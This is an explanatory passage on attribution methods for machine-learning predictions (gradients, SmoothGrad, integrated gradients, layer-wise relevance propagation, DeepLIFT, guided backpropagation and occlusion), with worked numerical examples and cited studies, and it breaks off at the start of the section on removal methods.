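# Attribution methods: tracing a model's prediction to its input variables, and what heatmaps show

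## What does it mean to trace a prediction to its inputs?

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring the parts of its input. Suppose an image classifier, a program trained to name what a photograph shows, labels a picture of a garden "dog". An attribution method scores each pixel, or each patch of pixels, by how much it contributed to that label. Displaying the scores as colours over the photograph produces a heatmap, which shows whether the high scores fall on the animal, the lawn or a watermark. Developers use such scores to look for faults in a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that doctors could also use them to see which part of a scan led to a network's diagnosis.

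### Definitions

The model is a function f that takes an input x, made up of numbers x1, …, xd, and returns one or more numbers. An *input variable* is any part of the input that can receive a score, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table (the literature often says "feature"). The *target score* is the single number being explained. A classifier returns a score for each class, so for the garden picture the target score would be the one for "dog". An *attribution* is a list of scores φ1, …, φd, one for each input variable, for one prediction on one input. A negative score means that the variable lowered the target score.

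Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a *baseline*, a reference input x′ such as an all-black image. Their reason is that blame implies a comparison. People who hold a cause responsible for something have in mind what would have happened without it, and the baseline stands in for "without it". Many methods, though not all, also have the property of *completeness*, which means that the scores add up to the gap between the target score at the input and the target score at the baseline:

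φ1 + … + φd = f(x) − f(x′)

The word "attribution" has two other uses in machine learning, which *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses alongside input attribution. Training-data attribution scores training examples by their influence on a prediction. Component attribution scores the network's internal parts, such as neurons or layers. Input attribution does neither. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) points out that a heatmap may highlight a zebra's stripes without showing whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from something else in its training set.

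Most models in this literature are neural networks, which are chains of layers that each contain many small units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training sets the weights. A common nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The *gradient* of the target score gives, for each input variable, the rate at which the score would change if that variable moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one pass from the output layer back to the input, so the gradient takes little computation even for a large image. ReLU is flat below zero, so a unit whose sum is negative passes no gradient back to its inputs.

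### The choices behind every attribution

The user chooses what counts as an input variable. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A user can score each number separately, add up the scores of the three colour values in each pixel, or pool the scores over larger regions. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a study that used only two regions, the box around an object and everything outside it, to measure how much a model relied on the object and how much on its surroundings.

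The analyst must also choose which number to explain. For a classifier, this is usually the logit, the raw class score before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The choice matters because the probabilities sum to one, so a pixel can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the score for "cat", without changing the "dog" logit.

The same prediction can have different correct attributions, depending on the baseline, which is the input it is compared with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), two standard methods attribute 0.5 to each variable. With the baseline (1, 0), one of those methods attributes 1 to x2 and 0 to x1, because only x2 differs from the baseline.

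The remaining choice, the rule for dividing the credit, accounts for most of the differences between methods. Sarpong and Commey break this rule down into smaller choices: what it means for a variable to be absent, which path leads from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs count as neighbours, and how a score passes back through the layers. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". These choices can greatly change the resulting map. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) show markedly different maps from nine popular methods for the same picture of a bird.

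The same scheme works for different kinds of data. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from a table with columns for income, debts and years in the present job, and the baseline is the average applicant, who scores 50. If one applicant scores 70, a complete attribution might give +25 to income, −10 to debts and +5 to years in the job, which add up to the 20-point difference from the baseline. For a model that rates film reviews, the variables are words. In "slow but moving", the word "slow" might get a negative score and "moving" a positive one, against a baseline that replaces the numbers representing the words with zeros. For an image classifier, the variables are pixels or regions, and a heatmap shows their scores as colours because nobody could read a list of 50,000 pixel scores.

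### Sensitivity, contribution and information about the world

Readers can easily use a heatmap to answer the wrong question. *Sensitivity* is how the target score would change if a variable changed a little. *Contribution* is how much of the target score on this input the variable's actual value produced. *Information* is whether the variable carries any information about the right answer in the world, whatever the model does with it.

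Sensitivity and contribution maps can highlight different parts of the same image. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) computed both for a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity map had high values on the empty street because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the scooter score, even though a bare street is no evidence of a scooter. The contribution map highlighted only scooter-like structures. For a network that detects cars, Montavon and colleagues describe sensitivity as the answer to "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contrast it with the more basic question "what makes this image a car?"

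A good model may need a variable that carries no information about the answer by itself. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model predicts better if it corrects the reading for the patient's age. Age is then a *suppressor*, a variable that is unrelated to the disease but affects the prediction because it helps the model cancel noise in another variable. Haufe and colleagues also warn about acting on scores. A model may lower its estimate of disease when a symptom disappears, even if a treatment removed the symptom without changing the disease.

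### The linear model

When a model only multiplies its variables by fixed weights and adds the results, there is little dispute about how much each variable contributes. Let f = 3a + 2b, with a baseline of zero for both variables. The contribution scores are then 3a and 2b. At a = 1 and b = 10, the output is 23, of which a contributes 3 and b contributes 20. The sensitivities are the weights, 3 and 2, at every input, so in this example a contributes much less than b even though the output is more sensitive to a. With another baseline (a′, b′), the scores are 3(a − a′) and 2(b − b′).

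Three conditions are enough to force this result:

- The attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions (linearity), so 3a and 2b can be treated as separate models.
- A variable that never affects the output scores zero, so b gets nothing from 3a and a gets nothing from 2b.
- Completeness then leaves the whole of 3a to a and the whole of 2b to b.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove more generally that, on a linear model, any method that meets these conditions must return the slope times the difference between input and baseline. On a smooth curved model, it returns the same kind of product plus a remainder, and under a further continuity condition the model's curvature bounds that remainder.

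The answer is nearly uncontested, but Taimeskhanov and Garreau themselves reject two of the conditions, completeness and the zero rule, as too restrictive. One version of their alternative scores each variable by averaging the model's output over all values of the other variable. For inputs between 0 and 1, the score would be 3a + 1 for a and 2b + 1.5 for b.

Even under the standard answer, an input's score does not measure how much information that input carries about the right answer. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the suppressor problem to two variables. The right answer z is either 1 or −1, x2 is a disturbance unrelated to z, and x1 = z + x2. The model f = x1 − x2 then recovers z perfectly. If z is 1 and the disturbance is 5, the inputs are 6 and 5, and with a zero baseline their scores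 are 6 and −5. The −5 correctly gives x2's contribution to the output, but x2 alone predicts z no better than chance.

Haufe and colleagues take such examples as grounds for doubting that "using" a variable has a clear meaning, even in a linear model. Editing the input value of x2 alone changes the output, but a real change in the disturbance changes x1 and x2 together and leaves the output unchanged.

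### When variables act together

Most models do more than add. They multiply variables, or let one variable matter only when another is large, and then the argument for the linear case runs out. A small function is enough to show where:

f(x1, x2, x3) = 2·x1 + x2²·x3

At the input (1, 2, 3) the output is 2 + 4·3 = 14. With a baseline of zero for all three variables, the baseline output is 0, so the scores in a complete attribution sum to 14. The table lists the output for every way of keeping some variables at their actual values and setting the rest to zero.

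| Variables kept | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 2 |
| x1 and x3 | 2 |
| x2 and x3 | 12 |
| all three | 14 |

The variable x1 adds 2 whatever the others do, so its score is 2 by the same reasoning as in the linear case. The remaining 12 comes from x2 and x3 jointly. The joint effect of two variables is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output at the baseline. Here that is 12 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 12. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that, under modest assumptions, this is the only way to separate joint effects from individual ones.

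The 12 can be divided between x2 and x3 in several ways. Setting either variable alone to zero lowers the output by 12, so crediting each with the full drop would give a total of 24. Changing either variable alone from its baseline value adds nothing, so credit on that basis would total 0. Completeness requires only that the credits sum to 12, so it allows splits of 6 and 6, 8 and 4, or 12 and 0. An equal split can be justified because each variable adds nothing without the other, and a split of 8 for x2 and 4 for x3 because x2 enters the product twice and x3 once. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which variables can be added, give the equal split. Integrated gradients, which accumulates slopes on the straight line from baseline to input, gives 8 and 4.

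Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, work through a very similar function, x1 + x1·x2², and find the same two patterns. A simpler method, gradient times input, produces a third pattern, in which the shares of the joint term add up to three times the term.

Intuitions about how to divide credit between variables differ from case to case. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2 with both variables equal to 2, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find a division of 100 to 1 much fairer than an equal split, which ignores the hundredfold difference in exponents. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed integrated gradients, consider min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3 with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 sets the minimum, while the Shapley approach gives each variable half. They nevertheless say it is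 "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Both rules come from earlier work in economics on how to divide the cost of a joint project fairly among its participants.

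## How do methods that work backwards through the network assign credit?

Integrated gradients belongs to a family of methods that start at the target score and work back through the layers to the input variables. Most need one backward pass and the rest need tens or hundreds, regardless of how many pixels the image has. The simplest method returns the gradient itself. The others take the gradient at different points or modify the signal as it passes back through the network.

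### The plain gradient

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman scored the pixels of a photograph by the gradient of the class score. Their argument starts from the linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the pixel affects the score. An image classifier is far from linear, but very close to any one image a linear approximation works, and its weights are the gradient:

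f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σi δi · ∂f/∂xi  for a small change δ

A colour pixel has three values and therefore three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value, which gave a map of how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel.

They tested whether such maps locate objects by entering the 2013 localisation contest of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network was trained on 1.2 million photographs with class labels but no object outlines. They used a colour-segmentation program to turn each map into a box around the object, and their error rate, with five guesses per image, was 46.4%. The winner, which had training data on object positions, had an error rate of 29.9%. The gradient clearly carries information about where the object is, but accurate boxes cannot establish what the network relied on.

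Taking absolute values discards the sign of each gradient, and *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to do this for natural photographs. A white ball on a dark background has positive gradients, because brighter pixels make it stand out more, and a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones, so the sign reflects contrast with the background as much as evidence for the ball. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits because they are always white on black.

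### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the value of its variable turns a sensitivity into an estimate of contribution:

φi = xi · ∂f/∂xi

The method goes back to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports that it was first meant to make maps sharper. Geometrically, the gradient defines a tangent to the function at the input, and the method follows this tangent back to an input of zeros. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) expresses the same idea as a first-order Taylor expansion with a zero baseline. For a linear model without a constant term, the scores are exact because the tangent and the function coincide.

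On a curved function, the tangent can be far from the function itself. In the earlier example, f = 2·x1 + x2²·x3, the output at the input (1, 2, 3) is 14. The gradient there is (2, 12, 4), because the slope for x2 is 2·x2·x3 = 12 and the slope for x3 is x2² = 4. Gradient times input gives (2, 24, 12), which adds up to 38. The total is too high because the method counts the joint term three times, as mentioned earlier. That term is a product of three factors (x2 twice and x3 once), and each factor adds the term's full value of 12 to the total.

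Kinks cause a different error. A unit in a network usually adds a constant, its *bias*, to the weighted sum before it applies ReLU. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit with a bias of −10, whose output is ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99 the unit is off and x gets a score of zero. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but the gradient has jumped to 1 and x gets a score of 10.01. The difference of −10 between the score and the output comes from the bias, which the map does not show.

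The sharpness of these maps can also come from the photograph itself. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the photograph produces an edge in the product even if the gradient map has none there. If zero stands for black, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised it perfectly.

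### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps usually look grainy, with high scores on pixels that seem random to a person. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates over distances too small to matter. They took one image, moved it slowly towards a noisy copy that people cannot tell from the original, and tracked the gradient for a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradient swung strongly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

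φi = (1/n) · Σk ∂f/∂xi (x + εk)

Each εk is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. They found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little further visible difference. The same averaging also works with other methods, including integrated gradients.

Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad maps more coherent than plain gradient or integrated gradients maps in a random sample of 200 images. They compared the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to measure against, and they present fluctuating gradients as a conjectured explanation for the noise in the maps. SmoothGrad also introduces some noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) observes that the noise added to the image pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, where the gradient describes impossible images,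 and estimates the share of this built-in noise at up to about 12.6%.

### Saturation

All three methods fail when a network has saturated, that is, when its output has levelled off and small changes no longer affect it. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of two inputs and one hidden unit:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

At (0, 0) the hidden unit outputs 1 and f is 0. At (1, 1) the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the unit outputs 0 and f is 1. The two inputs have together raised the output from 0 to 1, but the ReLU is flat at −1, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero for each variable. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because with noise at 20% of a range from 0 to 1, only about one noisy copy in 5,000 would leave the flat region.

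Removing one input at a time fails as well, because either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

Large image classifiers show the same pattern. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracks the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, as a photograph fades in from a baseline. The score for the correct class climbs early and then flattens, so the gradient at the full photograph misses most of what produced the score.

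### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved the problem by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. For a function of one variable, the total rise between two points is the integral of the slope between them. With many variables a path has to connect the baseline x′ to the input x, and the simplest is the straight line, which moves all variables in step. A number α running from 0 to 1 marks the position x′ + α(x − x′) on the line. When α grows by a small amount dα, variable i moves by (xi − xi′)·dα, and this movement changes the output by that amount times the local slope. Adding up these changes for variable i gives its score:

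φi = (xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Completeness follows in two lines. Write g(α) for the output at position α. The chain rule gives the first line, and the fundamental theorem of calculus gives the second:

g′(α) = Σi (xi − xi′) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))

f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = φ1 + … + φd

A few kinks along the line do no harm, since single points add nothing to an integral.

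On the saturated network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). The sum inside the ReLU is 1 − 2α, which is positive only in the first half of the line. Both slopes are 1 in that half and 0 in the second, so each integral is 0.5. Each variable moves by 1, so each scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the full rise in the output, even though the gradient at the endpoint is 0.

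The same calculation gives the split of 8 and 4 in the three-variable example. At position α the slope for x2 is 2·(2α)·(3α) = 12α², whose integral is 4, and x2 moves by 2, so it receives 8. The slope for x3 is 4α², whose integral is 4/3, and x3 moves by 3, so it receives 4.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 12 | 4 | (not a decomposition) |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 24 | 12 | 38 |
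| Integrated gradients | 2 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Programs approximate the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, m is too small. On the three-variable function, their formula gives a total of 15.86 with 10 points and 14.36 with 50. This check detects only errors in the integral, so every baseline passes it, including a poor one.

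Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients is, in a certain sense, the only method with its properties. Counterexamples later appeared. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

### The baseline problem

The formula multiplies the distance from the baseline by the accumulated gradients, as *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes. If a pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline, the distance is zero and so is the score, however large the gradients. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a photograph of a killer whale whose map leaves out the black parts of the animal. A white baseline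 would leave out the white parts, and a baseline of any other single colour would leave out pixels of that colour.

The same problem occurs with tabular data. The article's example is a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar of zero, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives blood sugar no importance, although that value would be fatal.

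The method gives a black pixel no credit when the baseline is black, which is correct as a measure of difference from the baseline. It is a mistake to conclude that the pixel has no importance to the model, because zero is a real measurement and black is a real colour. Sarpong and Commey describe the converse error, in which the scores of the remaining pixels reflect both their importance to the model and the mere fact that they are not zero.

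Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a target score near zero and carries no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because an image of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance can score near zero for "elephant" and still contain a lot of structure, which would show up in the attribution. They consider a black image suitable for object recognition, and say that random noise would also work but black may give cleaner edges. They defend the all-zero baseline for text, which corresponds to no actual text, by saying that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

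Sarpong and Commey note that the early part of the straight line from a black image runs through inputs unlike the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. Yet in a saturating network, most of the credit comes from this part.

The choice of baseline has a large effect on integrated gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet images, using a score called DiffID that combines the effects of inserting and deleting high-scored pixels (higher is better). With the same network and formula, integrated gradients scores 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

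### Other baselines and other paths

A blurred copy of the photograph avoids the blind spot for a single colour and stays closer to natural images. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so the method gives more credit to edges and fine texture than to smooth surfaces. Another candidate baseline is the valid image farthest from the input, in which every pixel differs from its original value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* argues that such an image represents missing information poorly because it contains a lot of information about the photograph. An image of random noise has no systematic blind spot, though a few of its pixels will match the input by chance, and the method will overlook those pixels.

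Averaging over many baselines removes these accidents. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced *expected gradients*, which takes its baselines from a whole distribution D, usually the training data:

φi = average of (xi − xi′) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)), with x′ drawn from D and α drawn evenly from 0 to 1

Each draw uses one baseline and one point on its line, so the calculation need not take more computation than ordinary integrated gradients. The scores now add up to the target score minus its average over the baselines. A black pixel gets a score because most baselines are not black there. In a linear model where a pixel has weight w and averages 0.5 across the baselines, a black pixel scores −0.5w.

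The analyst still has to choose the distribution of baselines. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background when the baselines are training images. This may be because each baseline photograph brings its own objects and scenery into the comparison. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) proposes using noise centred on mid-grey and clipped to the valid range, which requires neither training data nor the generative model that some newer methods use to construct baselines.

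Other researchers keep the baseline and change the path. Completeness holds for any smooth path, but how credit is divided depends on the path. For the joint term x2²·x3 in the example, moving x2 to its final value before x3 gives all 12 to x3, because x2 has no effect while x3 is zero. The opposite order gives all 12 to x2. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) lets the network influence the path by moving the least important pixels first, and its example map for a flower pot has less noise outside the pot. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses a path that introduces coarse structure before fine detail. In the comparison of three baselines, its DiffID varied by 0.03, against 0.15 for the straight line.

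Changing the path from the baseline to the input does not necessarily give black pixels a nonzero score. If the baseline is black and each pixel moves only between its baseline value and its actual value, a black pixel never changes and still scores zero.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a method that treats the target score as a quantity called relevance and passes it down from each layer to the layer below. The relevance in every layer should add up to the same total, a principle called conservation. The method needs neither a baseline nor a derivative.

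f(x) = … = sum of relevance in layer 2 = sum of relevance in layer 1

Conservation does not say who should get what. Bach and colleagues themselves describe a rule that conserves relevance and gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so that no input could ever count against it. They therefore tied the shares to what happened when the network made its prediction. Suppose unit j receives the contribution zij = xi·wij from unit i below it, where wij is the weight of the connection. With its bias bj, the unit's sum is zj = Σi zij + bj. If unit j has relevance Rj, the basic rule passes to unit i the fraction

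Ri←j = (zij / zj) · Rj

and unit i adds up what it receives from all the units above. A unit that pushed against the sum receives relevance of the opposite sign.

A small network without biases shows the rule at work. It has two hidden units and an output that combines them:

h1 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2),  h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2),  f = 2·h1 + h2

At the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the hidden units are h1 = 1 and h2 = 3, and the output is 5. Unit h1 contributes 2 to the output and h2 contributes 3, so these are their relevances. The sum in h1 is 1, made up of 3 from x1 and −2 from x2, so its relevance of 2 splits into (3/1)·2 = 6 for x1 and (−2/1)·2 = −4 for x2. The sum in h2 is 3, made up of 1 from x1 and 2 from x2, so its relevance of 3 splits into 1 for x1 and 2 for x2. In total, x1 receives 7 and x2 receives −2, which add up to the output of 5.

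The fractions can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 10 and −9.9, its sum is 0.1, and one unit of relevance splits into 100 and −99. The *epsilon rule* limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Ri←j = zij / (zj + ε·sign(zj)) · Rj

With ε = 1 the shares shrink to about 9.1 and −9. But ε absorbs some of the relevance, and a very large ε absorbs almost all of it. Biases also receive a share. If a unit receives 6 from its inputs and has a bias of −2, its sum is 4. When its relevance is 4, it passes 6 down to its inputs, so relevance is conserved only if the bias's −2 is counted too.

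The *alpha-beta rule* controls the cancellation by handling positive and negative contributions separately:

Ri←j = (α · zij⁺/zj⁺ + β · zij⁻/zj⁻) · Rj,  with α + β = 1

Here zij⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, zj⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions to the unit (including a positive bias), and superscript minus signs mark the negative counterparts. Many later papers write the second term with a minus sign, so the condition becomes α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only inputs that contributed positively to a unit receive its relevance.

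The table shows the three rules applied to the lower layer of the example network, starting each time from relevances of 2 for h1 and 3 for h2.

| Rule | h1 to x1 | h1 to x2 | h2 to x1 | h2 to x2 | Total x1 | Total x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | −2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 | −0.5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The rules differ even in the sign of the credit they give x2. Setting x2 to zero would raise the output from 5 to 7, matching the basic rule's −2, while setting x1 to zero would lower it from 5 to 2, matching the alpha-beta rule's 3. Practitioners often mix rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the final layer of a tissue-image classifier and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional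 layers, which scan the image with small filters. Transformers, the networks behind language models, need further rules because they multiply activations with each other.

### When relevance propagation equals gradient times input

Gradient times input gives the same scores as the basic rule, 7 and −2. Both hidden units are on, so the gradient is 2·3 + 1 = 7 for x1 and −2 + 1 = −1 for x2. Multiplying by the inputs 1 and 2 gives 7 and −2.

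Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule, with ε small enough to ignore, is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with one substitution, followed by multiplication with the input. Where backpropagation multiplies the signal by the slope of the nonlinear function, relevance propagation multiplies it by the ratio of the function's output to its input, f(z)/z. For ReLU, both the slope and the ratio are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. The epsilon rule therefore reduces to gradient times input whenever ReLU is the only nonlinear function in the network, ε is negligible and the biases keep their share of the relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the scores as gradient times input, which involves no division and so needs no ε.

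The epsilon rule therefore fails in the flat region of the saturated network, although Sundararajan and colleagues count relevance propagation among the methods that avoid the problem of flat regions. At (1, 1) the hidden unit outputs 0, so it contributes nothing to the final sum. The constant 1 absorbs all the relevance, and both inputs score zero.

The equality does not hold for other nonlinear functions, and the difference can be large. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that outputs 0.5 at zero, has a slope of at most 0.25, while its ratio f(z)/z is about 50 at z = 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid units because the scores were concentrated on a few pixels. The alpha-beta rule does not in general reduce to gradient times input, even with ReLU.

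### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues presented in full in 2017, returns to using a baseline, which they call the reference. It runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline, and records how much every unit changed between the two runs. It then explains the change in the output by the changes in the inputs. Each step back through the network uses a *multiplier*, the contribution to a change divided by the size of the change that caused it. Multipliers combine from layer to layer as slopes do in backpropagation, so one backward pass is enough.

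For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear function with a single input, the *Rescale rule* uses

m = Δy / Δz = (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

where z and z′ are the unit's sums on the input and on the baseline. The multiplier is thus the average slope between the two runs, which can be positive even where the slope at the input is zero. In the saturated network the sum inside the ReLU goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, a change of −2, while the unit's output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The multiplier is 0.5. Each input changed the sum by −1, and so changed the unit by −0.5 and the output by +0.5. DeepLIFT gives 0.5 to each variable, as integrated gradients does. It also removes the jump at the kink of ReLU(x − 10): with a baseline of zero, an input of 10.01 scores 0.01.

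Averaging the slope unit by unit is not quite the same as averaging it along a path through the whole network, but Ancona and colleagues found the two methods' scores very highly correlated on several image and text classifiers, and consider DeepLIFT a good and faster approximation. DeepLIFT failed in a network whose units multiply their inputs, where its scores no longer added up to the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection: average slopes do not obey the chain rule exactly, so two networks that compute the same function with different internal wiring can get different scores. This objection applies to relevance propagation too.

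The Rescale rule can also miss one input's contribution and give all the credit to another. A network can compute the earlier example, min(x1, x2), as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the ReLU outputs zero, as it does at a zero baseline, so its multiplier is zero and x1 gets all the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the positive and negative changes to a unit's input and averages each one's effect over the two orders in which they can act, as a Shapley calculation does. Here x1 changes the ReLU's input by +1 and x2 changes it by −3. The positive change raises the ReLU's output by 1 if it acts first and by 0 if it acts second, so it gets 0.5. The negative change likewise gets −0.5. The formula subtracts the ReLU's output from x1, so x1 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x2 scores 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

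To test whether the difference matters, Shrikumar and colleagues built artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted short patterns to which two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind. They therefore knew which letters should matter, which is rare in this field. One output of their network had to detect sequences with both patterns. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule occasionally gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less for this output, even though the answer depended on it. RevealCancel did not make this mistake. They also compared methods on handwritten digits by erasing up to 20% of the pixels to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel did best. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation is uncommon in that kind of network.

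### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two other methods change only how the backward signal is handled at each ReLU. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used *deconvolution* to display the patterns in an image that activate a unit deep inside a network. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure differs from backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Let z be the sum that entered a ReLU when the network made its prediction, and let R be the backward signal that reaches it.

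- The gradient passes R on if z is positive and otherwise passes zero.
- Deconvolution passes R on if R itself is positive, whatever z was.
- *Guided backpropagation*, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, passes R on only if both z and R are positive.

| z | R | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
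| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues wanted a method for networks without pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Deconvolution uses a record of where those values were, and without it failed to produce recognisable pictures from the higher layers. Guided backpropagation worked with or without the record and gave sharper pictures. Dropping the negative signals removes much of the clutter because it removes the influence of units that lower the activation under study.

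It also removes information. Shrikumar and colleagues note that neither method reliably shows inputs that count against a class. Both also give zero for the saturated network, because the signal that reaches its ReLU is −1 and both methods block negative signals. The result is no longer the gradient of anything, and neither method has a completeness property, so the size of a score has no definite meaning.

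The sharp pictures from guided backpropagation are also poor at telling classes apart. In images with two recognisable objects, Smilkov and colleagues found that it was the worst of the methods they compared at separating the evidence for the two classes. In the DNA experiment, it gave positive scores to TAL1 patterns for an output that depended only on GATA1. Grad-CAM, a later method that produces coarse maps, distinguishes classes better, but combining it with guided backpropagation, as many users do, does not remove this weakness. In later experiments, guided backpropagation also produced much the same picture after random numbers replaced the trained weights.

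## How do methods that remove inputs assign credit?

Removal methods score input variables by taking some of them away, running the model again and recording how the target score changes. They need only the model's output, so they work for any kind of model, including decision trees, which have no useful gradient. However, they take a lot of computation because every altered input needs its own run. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 published removal methods, which differ in how they remove variables, which output they track and how they turn the changes into scores. The paper traces their reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are the same except that one lacks a single circumstance.

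### Occlusion

The simplest method removes one variable at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* covered one part of a photograph after another with a grey square and recorded the classifier's output each time. The aim was to find out whether the network recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings. The score of a variable, or of a patch, is the drop in output when a stand-in value replaces it:

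φi = f(x) − f(x with variable i replaced)

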